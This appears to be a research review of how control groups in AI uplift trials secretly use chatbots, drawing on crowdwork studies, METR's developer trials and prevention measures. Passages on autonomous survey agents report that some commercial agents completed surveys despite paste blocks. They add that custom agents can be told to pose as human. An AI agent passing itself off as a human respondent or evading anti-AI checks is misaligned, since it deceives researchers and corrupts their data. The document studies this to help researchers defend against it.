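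Later estimates for ordinary surveys are far lower on Prolific, but not on MTurk. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) ran a detector on open-ended answers from three surveys. It labelled 49% as AI-written in an MTurk survey on energy from July 2023, 25% in an MTurk survey on cybercrime from June 2024, and 18% in a Prolific survey on software from March 2024.

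The clearest comparison between platforms is by Xu and Malkin, who ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in 2025. Their checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk for AI use. Some of the MTurk participants may have claimed to use AI because they were clicking at random. Many may not have been independent participants, since 41% of the MTurk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. If 84% of controls used AI, a trial would need about 38 times as many participants as one whose controls used none. MTurk is unsuitable for recruiting a control group that must not use AI.

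### Automated agents

Agents that complete a survey without human help have so far added little to these figures. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and automatically checked each respondent's software environment. They detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged MTurk responses looked more like the work of traditional survey bots than of LLMs. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the flagged responses were of poor quality, while three chatbots that the researchers tested on the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

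In a pilot, the check recognized all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and did not flag any of the 124 that people had. With samples this small, it could still miss 2–3% of agents or wrongly flag 2–3% of people, and those error rates are higher than the rates of agent use the researchers measured on most platforms. The team also launched all of the pilot's agents itself, and someone who builds an agent to cheat may take more trouble to hide it. Prolific created the check, funded the study and employs two of its authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

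Other evidence about Prolific is consistent with a low rate. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark from March 2026 in which 98% of respondents passed a video check that agents passed in 17% of 240 runs. Almost no respondents had server addresses typical of agents. In the paper's own experiment on Prolific, a text detector classed all 456 comments from participants as human.

An allowance of 1% for agents is reasonable on a platform that checks identities, but it could soon be out of date. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) includes videos of bots, built through prompting alone, completing three typical behavioural experiments. It also concedes that the response-time patterns in one Prolific dataset, which the same researchers had earlier presented as evidence of bots, were not enough to establish that bots were present. In *The Bots Have Arrived*,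 Robinson writes that CloudResearch, another recruitment company, has detected fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys, after finding none a few months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates run from 1% to 84%, partly because researchers count different things. For a trial, c is the share of participants who use AI in that one study. The share of workers who have ever used AI is much larger, and the share of all submissions that involve it can be much smaller. c also tends to be higher in longer trials. If every control participant had a 1% chance of using AI in each session, about a third would have used it at least once after the 39 sessions of the virus-workflow trial. The real share would be lower if a few people account for most of the use, as they do on Prolific. Most of the other users would have used it only once or twice, so in a long trial c is better understood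 as the share of the work that involves AI.

An estimate of covert AI use can depend more on the detection method than on how much people actually used AI. Zhang, Katoh and Pei ran several detectors on the same 198 answers from Prolific. LLM detectors flagged 18%, 29%, 49% or 62% of the answers as AI-written, depending on the model. Zhang, Katoh and Pei also searched for answers that closely resembled ones they had generated themselves, and found none at the strictest setting. They trust the 18% most because that detector raised the fewest false alarms on answers from before ChatGPT, but it still wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of those older answers, depending on the survey. Correcting for false alarms at those rates lowers the 18% to between 5% and 17%, assuming the detector misses no AI-written answers.

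Task type probably explains most of the remaining gap within Prolific between roughly 35% for summaries in 2023 and 1% for submissions of every kind. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts text-rich tasks at the highest risk and studies with supervision or identity checks at lower risk. Browser-based cognitive tests are an emerging concern. The ChatGPT histories show that a multiple-choice format alone offers little protection.

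The rate of covert use also depends on instructions and safeguards. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that some published rates are inflated because the researchers had not first applied the usual methods for preventing and detecting AI use. (One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) This is a fair objection to quoting such a rate for all online research, but the rate is the right one to use for a trial that also takes no precautions.

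Hourly pay alone doesn't explain the differences in covert use between studies. The 2023 summary task paid about $15 an hour by the researchers' estimate, and so did Xu and Malkin's surveys, yet the estimates from these studies range from none to 84%. A bonus for good answers may matter more. The Argentine trial paid one, and about 13% of its controls used AI, but the trial also differed in many other ways. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered experiment on economic influences, with about 3,000 Prolific participants and comparison samples from other platforms, that runs until the end of December 2026.

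### Planning ranges

Evidence from outside online platforms is scarce. In the virus-workflow trial, 4 of 76 controls (5%) admitted some AI use, and others may have used it without admitting it. In METR's first developer trial, about 6% of the recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden showed AI use. Those programmers knew they were recording their screens, so unrecorded programmers could well break such a rule more often. The trial also took place in early 2025, when it was easier to find programmers willing to work without AI.

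The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, and the upper ends for laboratories and workplaces are little better than guesses. Each range estimates the share of controls who get substantial help from AI on the measured task. The ranges do not apply to MTurk. A trial should recruit enough people for the upper end of its range. At 15% contamination, that is about 1.4 times the sample needed with no contamination, and at 35% it is about 2.4 times. A pilot with the intended participants and the real task, including any bonus, will give a better estimate than the table.

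| Setting | Controls who may use AI | Main evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open online task, with no rule against AI and no monitoring | 1–10% for a short opinion survey; 10–35% if people must write or solve something | 1% of submissions in Sehgal and colleagues; 8% in Xu and Malkin; roughly 35% for summaries in 2023 | Good for surveys on Prolific; **thin** for scored tasks, where the main estimates are from 2023 |
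| Monitored online task, with a rule against AI and a record of keystrokes and pasting | 5–15% | About 9% in Asher and colleagues; none of 50 in Xu and Malkin | Fair, but **thin** on the use of a second device |
| Supervised laboratory | 0–5% for a single session; 5–15% if participants go home between sessions | 4 of 76 controls in the virus-workflow trial | **Thin**: one trial, which relied on participants' own reports, and no measured rate for single sessions |
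| Professionals at work | 5–20% | About 6% of recordings in METR's first developer trial | **Very thin**: 16 programmers who recorded their screens |

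## Choosing the control condition and finding people who will accept it

Whether a control participant counts as a covert AI user depends on what the trial forbids. Reading the AI summary above a page of search results breaks the rules of a trial that forbids all AI, but not those of a trial that permits ordinary search. Researchers therefore have to define "without AI" before they can estimate how many participants will break the rule.

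The control condition is the set of tools, help and rules the control group works with. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it varies widely between studies. Some studies gave controls only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave them access to human experts or different software. One expert noted that controls always have some technology. Code editors could complete a programmer's lines before the AI assistant Copilot existed, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to those editors.

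### Four versions of "without AI"

| What controls may use | Question the trial answers | How easily controls can breach it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | How much does AI add to what people know already? | Hard in a supervised room, apart from a hidden phone; trivial at home |
| Internet with AI blocked | How much does AI add to the rest of the web? | Easy, with a phone, a home computer or an AI site that the block misses |
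| Ordinary tools, including AI search summaries | How much does a dedicated AI tool add to what people use anyway? | Very easy, and often accidental, because permitted and forbidden AI can be a click apart |
| An older AI model | How much does the new model add to the old one? | Easy, but less tempting, because controls already have a capable assistant |

A control group without internet access lacks a search engine as well as a chatbot. In the hospital's trial, a doctor with the chatbot could ask it for the usual dose of a drug, while a doctor without internet would have to remember it. The chatbot's measured benefit would then include facts that anyone could have looked up. This condition suits questions about people who would have no internet connection, but it tends to exaggerate uplift for everyone else.

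Blocking AI but allowing the rest of the web gives a fairer comparison, and the virus-workflow trial did this. Researchers who choose this control usually want to recreate conditions before chatbots, but they can't restore the web of 2022 because AI has written part of today's web.

Allowing the control group to use ordinary tools reduces rule violations but does not make the group any less aided, because AI summaries still help its members. That help also grows as search engines improve, so a repeat of the same trial a year later will have stronger controls and may find less uplift from an identical chatbot.

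A trial that uses an older model as the control measures the gain from upgrading, not the gain over working without AI. Multiplying that gain by the older model's gain over no AI gives an estimate of the new model's total gain, provided that both trials used similar people and tasks. For example, if the old model makes people twice as fast as no AI, and the new one makes them 1.8 times as fast as the old one, then the new model makes them about 3.6 times as fast as no AI. Without a trial that has a no-AI control, the total gain remains unknown.

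### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

AI developers face a similar choice when they report on risk. They often decide whether to release a model based on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their published safety policies about which baseline they mean.

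The case for a post-AI baseline is that it fits the decision about whether to withhold a new model. Withholding it protects nobody if a free model already gives novices the same dangerous help. Paskov and colleagues add that comparisons with an outdated baseline may no longer reflect realistic conditions.

The argument against it is that small increases add up. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and that five successive models each raise this by 3 percentage points, to 20%. A developer that accepts any increase below 5 points would release all five, although together they quadruple the success rate. A trial of ordinary size would also probably find no significant difference for any model in the series, since detecting a rise from 17% to 20% with 80% power takes about 2,600 people per group, compared with 73 for the full rise from 5% to 20%.

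*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns that each model can appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Competition makes it worse, because each developer can include its rivals' models in its own baseline. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

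Comparisons with the two baselines measure different things, so a risk report needs both. A trial can provide both if it has three groups: one without AI, one with the best model already available and one with the new model. Including the group without AI is expensive, but a developer that omits it and reports only marginal risk has not measured how much total risk has risen.

Covert use in the group without AI would turn its pre-AI baseline into a partly post-AI one.

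### METR's trial of early 2025

A pre-AI control condition requires people who will work without AI. METR ran two trials with software developers, and such people were much harder to find by the second trial.

Becker and colleagues ran the first between February and June 2025. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI they liked. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

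The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. After adjustment for the forecasts, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The developers mostly accepted the control condition. Three of them left a total of seven tasks unfinished when AI was forbidden, and four left a total of six unfinished when it was allowed. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the task turned out to be too hard, and told the researchers that the AI rule was not the reason. Among developers who left no assigned task unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall result.

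On tasks where AI was forbidden, developers could not use generative AI tools, including autocomplete based on a language model, but they could use search engines, even those that use AI. The three violations in 54 labelled recordings therefore don't include any help from AI-assisted search. Some developers avoided accidental violations by switching to an editor without AI features for these tasks.

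Three out of 54 is 5.6%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of 1.2% to 15.4%. The earlier estimate that the trial measured about 78% of the effect of using AI therefore ranges from 68% to 82%. This range is a little too narrow because the calculation treats the recordings as independent. They came from at most 16 people, and a single careless developer could account for all three violations.

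### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR again randomized tasks that the developers had chosen, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

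| Developers | Period | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of those 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates differs clearly from zero. But a change as large as the one from +19% to −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two estimates were independent.

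METR nevertheless calls the new data an unreliable signal of what AI does for developers, mainly because of who and what were missing. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. (That is a share of developers. Nobody knows what share of tasks they held back.)

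One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose nine of his ten tasks take two hours each without AI, and AI shortens them by 10%. The tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces his total working time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%, but the saving on the nine tasks he submits is only 10%.

METR had other reasons for doubt. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some produced work of different quality in the two conditions, for example by writing more tests or documentation in one. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did something else while an AI agent worked on it.

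METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. The selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority probably includes the most active users of AI. METR's conclusion assumes that developers who refuse to work without AI gain more from it. In the first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. But TFD reanalyzed the second trial and estimated larger savings on the tasks where developers expected them, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

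METR thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and its interviews and surveys support this. But pay also fell between the two trials, as the AI improved, so we can't tell from the data how many of them would have accepted $150.

### How refusal differs from contamination

When people refuse to join a trial, the estimate can be too low for the population the researchers care about, even if everyone in the treatment group uses AI and no one in the control group does.

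Suppose that AI adds 5 points to the scores of 70% of a population and 20 points to the scores of the other 30%, who will not work without it. The average gain is 9.5 points. In a trial with no monitoring, the 30% enrol and use AI whichever group they are in, so their gains cancel out and the measured difference is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. If the researchers record every screen, the 30% stay away, and the measured difference among the rest is 5 points. Monitoring improves the estimate by removing the contamination, but the result is still little more than half the true average because the people who gain most from AI have refused to take part.

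The usual correction for contamination divides 3.5 points by the gap in uptake, 0.7, which gives 5 points. This is the average gain among people who obey, who are the same people who would have joined the strict trial. Neither trial shows how the other 30% would have performed without AI, because none of them worked without it. If researchers running the contaminated trial can measure covert use, they know that their estimate leaves out 30% of the population. Researchers running a strict trial learn this only if they count the people who decline and ask them why.

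The timing of a refusal matters too. People who decline before randomization are missing from both groups, so the comparison remains fair for those who took part, but people who quit after being told to work without AI are missing only from the control group. If developers abandon the hardest tasks they were assigned to do without AI, the remaining ones are easier than the tasks where AI was allowed, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

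A safety trial can be falsely reassuring if people refuse to work without AI, just as it can if the control group is contaminated. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial filled with volunteers content to work without AI may therefore understate what a practised user could do. Practised users who agree to serve as controls can instead make a trial overstate uplift if they have already lost some of their unaided skill.

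### Ways to get people to take part

METR has proposed several changes to its design, including shorter, more intensive experiments. Giving up AI for an afternoon is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving it up for months, and researchers can supervise an afternoon session. But short sessions suit short tasks. Eight weeks of laboratory work won't fit into an afternoon, and a brief trial may miss much of what people do with AI over a long project.

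Higher pay is the most direct remedy, but it could be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, on top of payment for the work. METR considers this weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and because some respondents named more than their whole salary. It also expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort. A flat increase will not remove the selection entirely, since the people who gain most from AI are likely to need the most compensation.

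Performance bonuses also tempt controls to cheat. An hourly rate is safer, as long as the researchers can check the hours, because it pays controls for the extra time they need and gives them no reason to finish sooner.

If researchers give everyone the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. But the result depends on which task the researchers choose. Becker and colleagues criticize an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a very basic web server and were 56% faster with AI. They argue that this task is unlike most software development and probably resembles much of the models' training data.

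The choice of tasks affects the measured uplift even if everyone follows the rules on AI use. A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's old workload of four documents and four code changes now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. With AI, the engineer completes four documents and eight code changes in a day, which would have taken 12 hours without it, so the uplift on this new workload is 50%. If AI instead cuts a code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one.

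The gain in the value of the engineer's work normally lies between those two figures. Some of the new tasks are worth doing only because AI has made them quick, so a trial that makes the control group do them by hand will overstate AI's value. Refusal biases the result in the opposite direction. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials fell somewhere between the old workload and the new one.

Researchers could also draw tasks at random from each developer's backlog, which would keep the work realistic without letting developers choose the tasks. But this would still miss much of their work, since about half of the tasks in METR's first trial did not appear on the project's formal list.

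If researchers randomize people instead of tasks, each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, and controls can put their AI tools away instead of switching back and forth. But developers who dislike doing half their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more, so METR expects more people to refuse. The design also has less statistical power because it compares different people. If the durations of one developer's tasks correlate at 0.2, then 800 tasks from 57 developers carry about as much information as 220 unrelated tasks. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the developers' forecasts in the first trial already accounted for most of the differences between them, and researchers can adjust for forecasts in either design.

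One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested making more use of staged releases. Companies often introduce a tool to some staff or customers before others because they can't supply everyone at once. The people still waiting form a control group, and none of them had to volunteer to go without the tool. This works only if the order of release is unrelated to skill or enthusiasm. Even then, people waiting for one chatbot can use another.

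For work that takes a day or less, the most promising approach is to give people a fixed task in a supervised session, pay them a generous hourly rate, and randomize each person to one condition. Workplace studies that last for months have no equally good option.

### What METR has run since

Since the second trial, much of METR's work on productivity has avoided asking anyone to give up AI. In an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. METR treats the implied time savings as a soft upper bound, because people turn to AI where they expect it to help and sometimes use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. Savings were greater for people who ran several AI agents at once. METR's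 earlier trials may have missed some of this benefit because developers had to work through tasks one at a time.

The survey relied on 349 workers' own judgement of how they would do without AI. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR warns that people may overestimate such gains. The developers in its first trial did so by about 40 percentage points.

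In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the AI developer Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on model performance data, staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. The study compared Anthropic with its own past, so there was no control group whose members could secretly use AI or refuse to work without it. But other things changed over the same period, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and it tentatively put the share at about 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,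 so outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

METR has also returned to randomization, with an older model as the control. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants have little reason to refuse this design because everyone gets a capable AI. To measure uplift over no AI, METR would still need people willing to spend eight hours on the task without it.

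## Preventing covert AI use

People who agree to work without AI may still open a chatbot. Researchers can ask them not to, give them less reason to, or make it harder. These measures range from one sentence in the instructions to weeks of supervision. The best evidence on the less demanding measures comes from an experiment with crowdworkers in July 2023, before ChatGPT could read images.

### The crowdwork experiments of 2023

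Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro ran two experiments on Prolific, later published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In the first, 161 workers each summarized the abstract of a medical paper in at least 100 words, and the instructions did not mention AI. A classifier like the one they had used on MTurk a few weeks earlier put AI use at about 35% (33.3%, 35.2% or 35.4%, depending on the method of counting). The classifier used only the text, but its results were consistent with the workers' behaviour. It labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied and pasted, and 9% when they had not.

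The second experiment, 20 days later, tested prevention. It split 720 workers among nine conditions, each pairing one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of hurdle. The indirect request asked workers to do their best to summarize the abstract in their own words. The direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would be monitoring. One hurdle presented the abstract as an image, and another disabled copying and pasting on the page. The table gives the classifier's estimates of AI use.

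| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request together with either hurdle reduced AI use by about 42%. In a trial where everyone in the treatment group uses AI, that would lower the sample needed from 1.9 to 1.4 times that of a trial with no covert AI use. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered use by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and the paste block by 7. The indirect request lowered it by 2, which could easily be chance. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) credits the paste block with halving AI use, but on its own the block reduced it from 27.6% to 24.1%.

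The hurdles probably worked by making AI less convenient. Across all conditions, workers who admitted using an LLM finished in 22% less time than the others, but AI users who faced a hurdle were not significantly faster.

The AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the rest. Earlier work had found that keyword retention correlates with human ratings of quality. The AI-labelled summaries also scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for the rest. This difference may be exaggerated, because a classifier that detects ChatGPT's style will tend to select similar texts. However, the difference in keywords also appeared when the researchers identified AI users from the workers' own reports.

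The direct request also lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro found a similar drop among summaries classified as human-written, so the loss of AI help doesn't explain it. They suspect that the request made workers wary of copying phrases from the original text. In an uplift trial, a request made only to the control group could therefore lower its unaided scores and exaggerate the benefit of AI. To avoid this, researchers should state in the instructions which ordinary methods, such as quoting, are still allowed.

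These figures describe the chatbots of 2023. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images two months after the experiment, and a participant can now photograph the screen with a phone, so showing text as an image has lost the most effectiveness. Browser agents have also made blocking paste less effective. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents each attempt every version of their privacy survey 30 times. Claude's agent completed the standard version 17 times and the version that blocked copy and paste 18 times, because it enters text without pasting. Perplexity's agent does paste, and its completions fell from 21 to 0. Gemini's agent refused every version.

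The request not to use AI worked better against these agents. Claude's agent then refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's finished only seven surveys, each time declining to promise that it would not use AI. Commercial agents may behave differently now, and people who build their own can instruct them to pose as human.

### Requests and warnings of penalties

A plain request is free, removes the excuse of not knowing the rule, and can include a promise to follow it. Xu and Malkin's request told participants that the study needed the real opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to complete the survey without AI. Suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the request had no effect, even before correcting for the study's other comparisons.

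Prolific recommends explaining the ban as well as stating it. Its *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* cites a fall in AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those numbers match a secondary measure in the 2023 experiment, which counted only summaries that workers finished implausibly fast or that contained text from ChatGPT's web page. With about 80 workers per condition, the fall is from roughly nine people to six, which is weak evidence. Two of the experiment's authors worked for Prolific.

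Researchers can also warn participants that they will lose their payment if they use AI. CloudResearch tested this on its own platform with three groups. One received no instruction about AI, one was told not to use it, and one was warned that the researchers would reject AI-assisted answers. According to CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, the ban alone reduced AI use somewhat, and the warning reduced it to one person in 100, though the true rate among people who are warned could be as high as about 5%. The company has an interest in the result and admits that its detection tools are fallible. Workers who expect a check may also take more care to disguise AI text.

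A threat deters people only if they expect researchers to act on it. Suppose a 20-minute task pays $5 and AI would save a worker ten minutes, worth $2.50 at the same rate. If a worker who is caught loses the fee, cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. In practice, the chance of losing the fee is far lower, because researchers on Prolific approve almost all AI-assisted submissions. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-written answers, 39% had rejected submissions and 30% had taken no action. Harsher enforcement would punish some honest people, because researchers often identify AI use by little more than writing style.

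Telling participants who will judge their work may also help. *When an AI Judges Your Work* found that having a human assess the work reduced ChatGPT use. A vague notice is probably not enough, since workers in the 2023 experiment who received no request had still read that the researchers would inspect some summaries by hand.

### Whether warnings backfire

Velutharambath and colleagues object that a warning may prompt the behaviour it forbids, since participants who had not thought of using ChatGPT might do so after seeing it named. Rilla and colleagues worry that mentioning AI and detection may change how honest participants answer, by making them self-conscious or suspicious that others are cheating.

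Warnings against AI use don't seem to give crowdworkers the idea of using it. In the 2023 experiment, estimated use was lowest with the request that named ChatGPT, under every hurdle, while the request that did not mention AI had almost no effect. The smaller tests by Xu and Malkin and by CloudResearch also found less AI use with an explicit ban than without one. Most crowdworkers already know about chatbots, so a warning can't give many of them the idea. It might give the idea to more people in groups that rarely use AI.

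A more serious possibility is that warnings make people hide their AI use. When there was no hurdle, the direct request reduced the share of workers who admitted using ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, but it reduced the classifier's estimate of use only from 27.6% to 24.0%. If the classifier is right, most of the drop in admissions came from workers who still used ChatGPT but no longer admitted it. The pattern is inconsistent, though, because with copy and paste disabled, more workers admitted using ChatGPT with the direct request (9.1%) than without it (4.9%).

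Rilla and colleagues do not measure how warnings affect honest participants. The nearest evidence is the drop in keywords, which suggests that a ban can change how people work even when they obey it.

Two experiments could provide better evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, listed in the economists' trial registry, varies what participants read about AI tools before a creative writing task. Kuruvila and colleagues are randomizing sanctions, base pay, bonuses and prevention tools in 24 combinations. Their sanctions condition combines moral persuasion with a monetary penalty, so it won't show which of the two works. For now, researchers should explicitly ban AI use and not rely on participants' admissions to find out who broke the ban.

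### Pay, and what practitioners recommend

Performance bonuses make warnings less effective. If the $5 task also offers a $5 bonus that the worker can win only with AI, and a worker who is caught loses both, cheating is profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least 75%. The calculation leaves out conscience, which restrains many people, but it shows why researchers should consider pay before surveillance.

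Several of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed held this view. The team approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Fifteen of the studies were randomized trials, and six were about biology. Paskov and colleagues conclude that contamination is familiar from older trials but that the standard remedies are inadequate for LLMs. They also describe a trade-off between realism and control, because long studies in natural settings give participants more chances to use AI or pass on what they learned from it.

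The practitioners suggested several remedies:

- monitoring the control group's LLM use and removing people who break the rules
- letting participants confess afterwards without penalty
- keeping the groups apart with staggered schedules or by recruiting from scattered places
- lending participants restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network

Several interviewees stressed that incentives should encourage people to comply, so that a study does not depend on monitoring and detection alone. Removing participants who break the rules can also unbalance the groups. The interviews record experience and opinion, not measured effects, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company.

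Paying participants without a performance bonus makes a study less realistic. Bonuses stand in for the motives people have in real work, and participants may not try very hard without them. Paskov and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. One compromise is to pay the bonus for things researchers can verify, such as attending every session or submitting a complete screen recording.

### Tasks that AI helps little with

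Participants have no reason to consult a chatbot on tasks it does badly. Rilla and colleagues suggest using visual illusions and questions about what other people believe, both of which models did poorly on in 2025, but they expect this protection to fade as models improve. An uplift trial can't rely on it, because there is no uplift to measure if AI doesn't help with the task.

Rilla and colleagues propose asking for spoken or filmed answers, which are harder to automate than typed text, although recording raises privacy concerns. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues recommended short, meaningful and engaging tasks. That advice is easy to follow, but little direct evidence supports it. Xu and Malkin found no significant difference in AI use between a five-minute and a ten-minute survey.

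### Hurdles on the page

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 MTurk workers, but at least 27.5% still appeared to use an LLM. The survey recorded no keystrokes from 13.7% of the workers, which suggests that they had turned off the page's scripts and could paste freely. Of the 51 workers, 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Some workers may have stopped trying because they could not easily use AI.

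Blocking paste also removes one of the clearest traces of covert AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving paste enabled and recording it. That is usually better for a trial, since knowing roughly how many controls cheated is more useful than a reduction of 7 points in 2023. An exception is a study that can record keystrokes in enough detail to recognize retyped text.

Images leave paste records intact, but they exclude some blind participants because screen readers can't read them, and they no longer stop anyone with a recent chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest admitting only people on phones, where switching between apps and copying text are more awkward. They add that assistants built into phones are eroding this advantage, and few people would want to write a long document on a phone.

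### Blocked sites, study-owned devices and supervision

Blocking AI websites prevents habitual and accidental use if the block also covers AI summaries in search results. The block needs constant updating because new services keep appearing. Allowing only listed sites is harder to evade than blocking listed ones, but it gives participants access to much less of the web. Participants can easily remove a block from their own computers. Study-owned laptops, as in the virus-workflow trial, solve that problem, but the study has to pay for them and participants have to work on an unfamiliar machine. Participants can still use AI on their phones under either measure.

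In-person supervision can prevent covert AI use. In a pilot study, Xu and Malkin brought 88 student volunteers into a room and saw none of them browse other websites, a common behavior among online participants. Supervision limits a trial to people who can travel to the site, and it takes staff time. A supervised video call widens recruitment, but a participant can still read from a script beside the screen. Xu and Malkin suggest two intermediate options, mandatory screen recording and the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. With either option, a participant can still use a second device.

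Supervisors can't stop control participants from learning from treated colleagues during breaks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence one another. If colleagues share advice within teams, for example, researchers can assign whole teams to the treatment or control group. They then need more participants, because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

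| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Fair: about 6 points less AI use in 2023 | Honest people may become too cautious | People ignore it |
| Warning of penalties | Weak: one company's own test | False accusations | Researchers rarely catch or punish anyone |
| Pay without performance bonuses | Weak: practitioners' experience | Less effort | A flat fee still rewards speed |
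| Tasks that AI does badly | Weak and quickly out of date | Unsuitable for uplift trials | Models improve |
| Copy and paste disabled | Fair for 2023: about 7 points less | Loses evidence of cheating | Retyping, or agents that type |
| Text shown as images | Out of date: about 8 points less in 2023 | Excludes people who use screen readers | Screenshots and photographs |
| Blocked sites | Practitioners' experience | Maintenance; may block useful pages | Phones and unlisted services |
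| Study-owned devices | Practitioners' experience | Equipment | Phones and home computers |
| Supervision in person | Little direct evidence | Staff time; fewer people can take part | Hidden phones; evenings at home |

### Choosing measures for two studies

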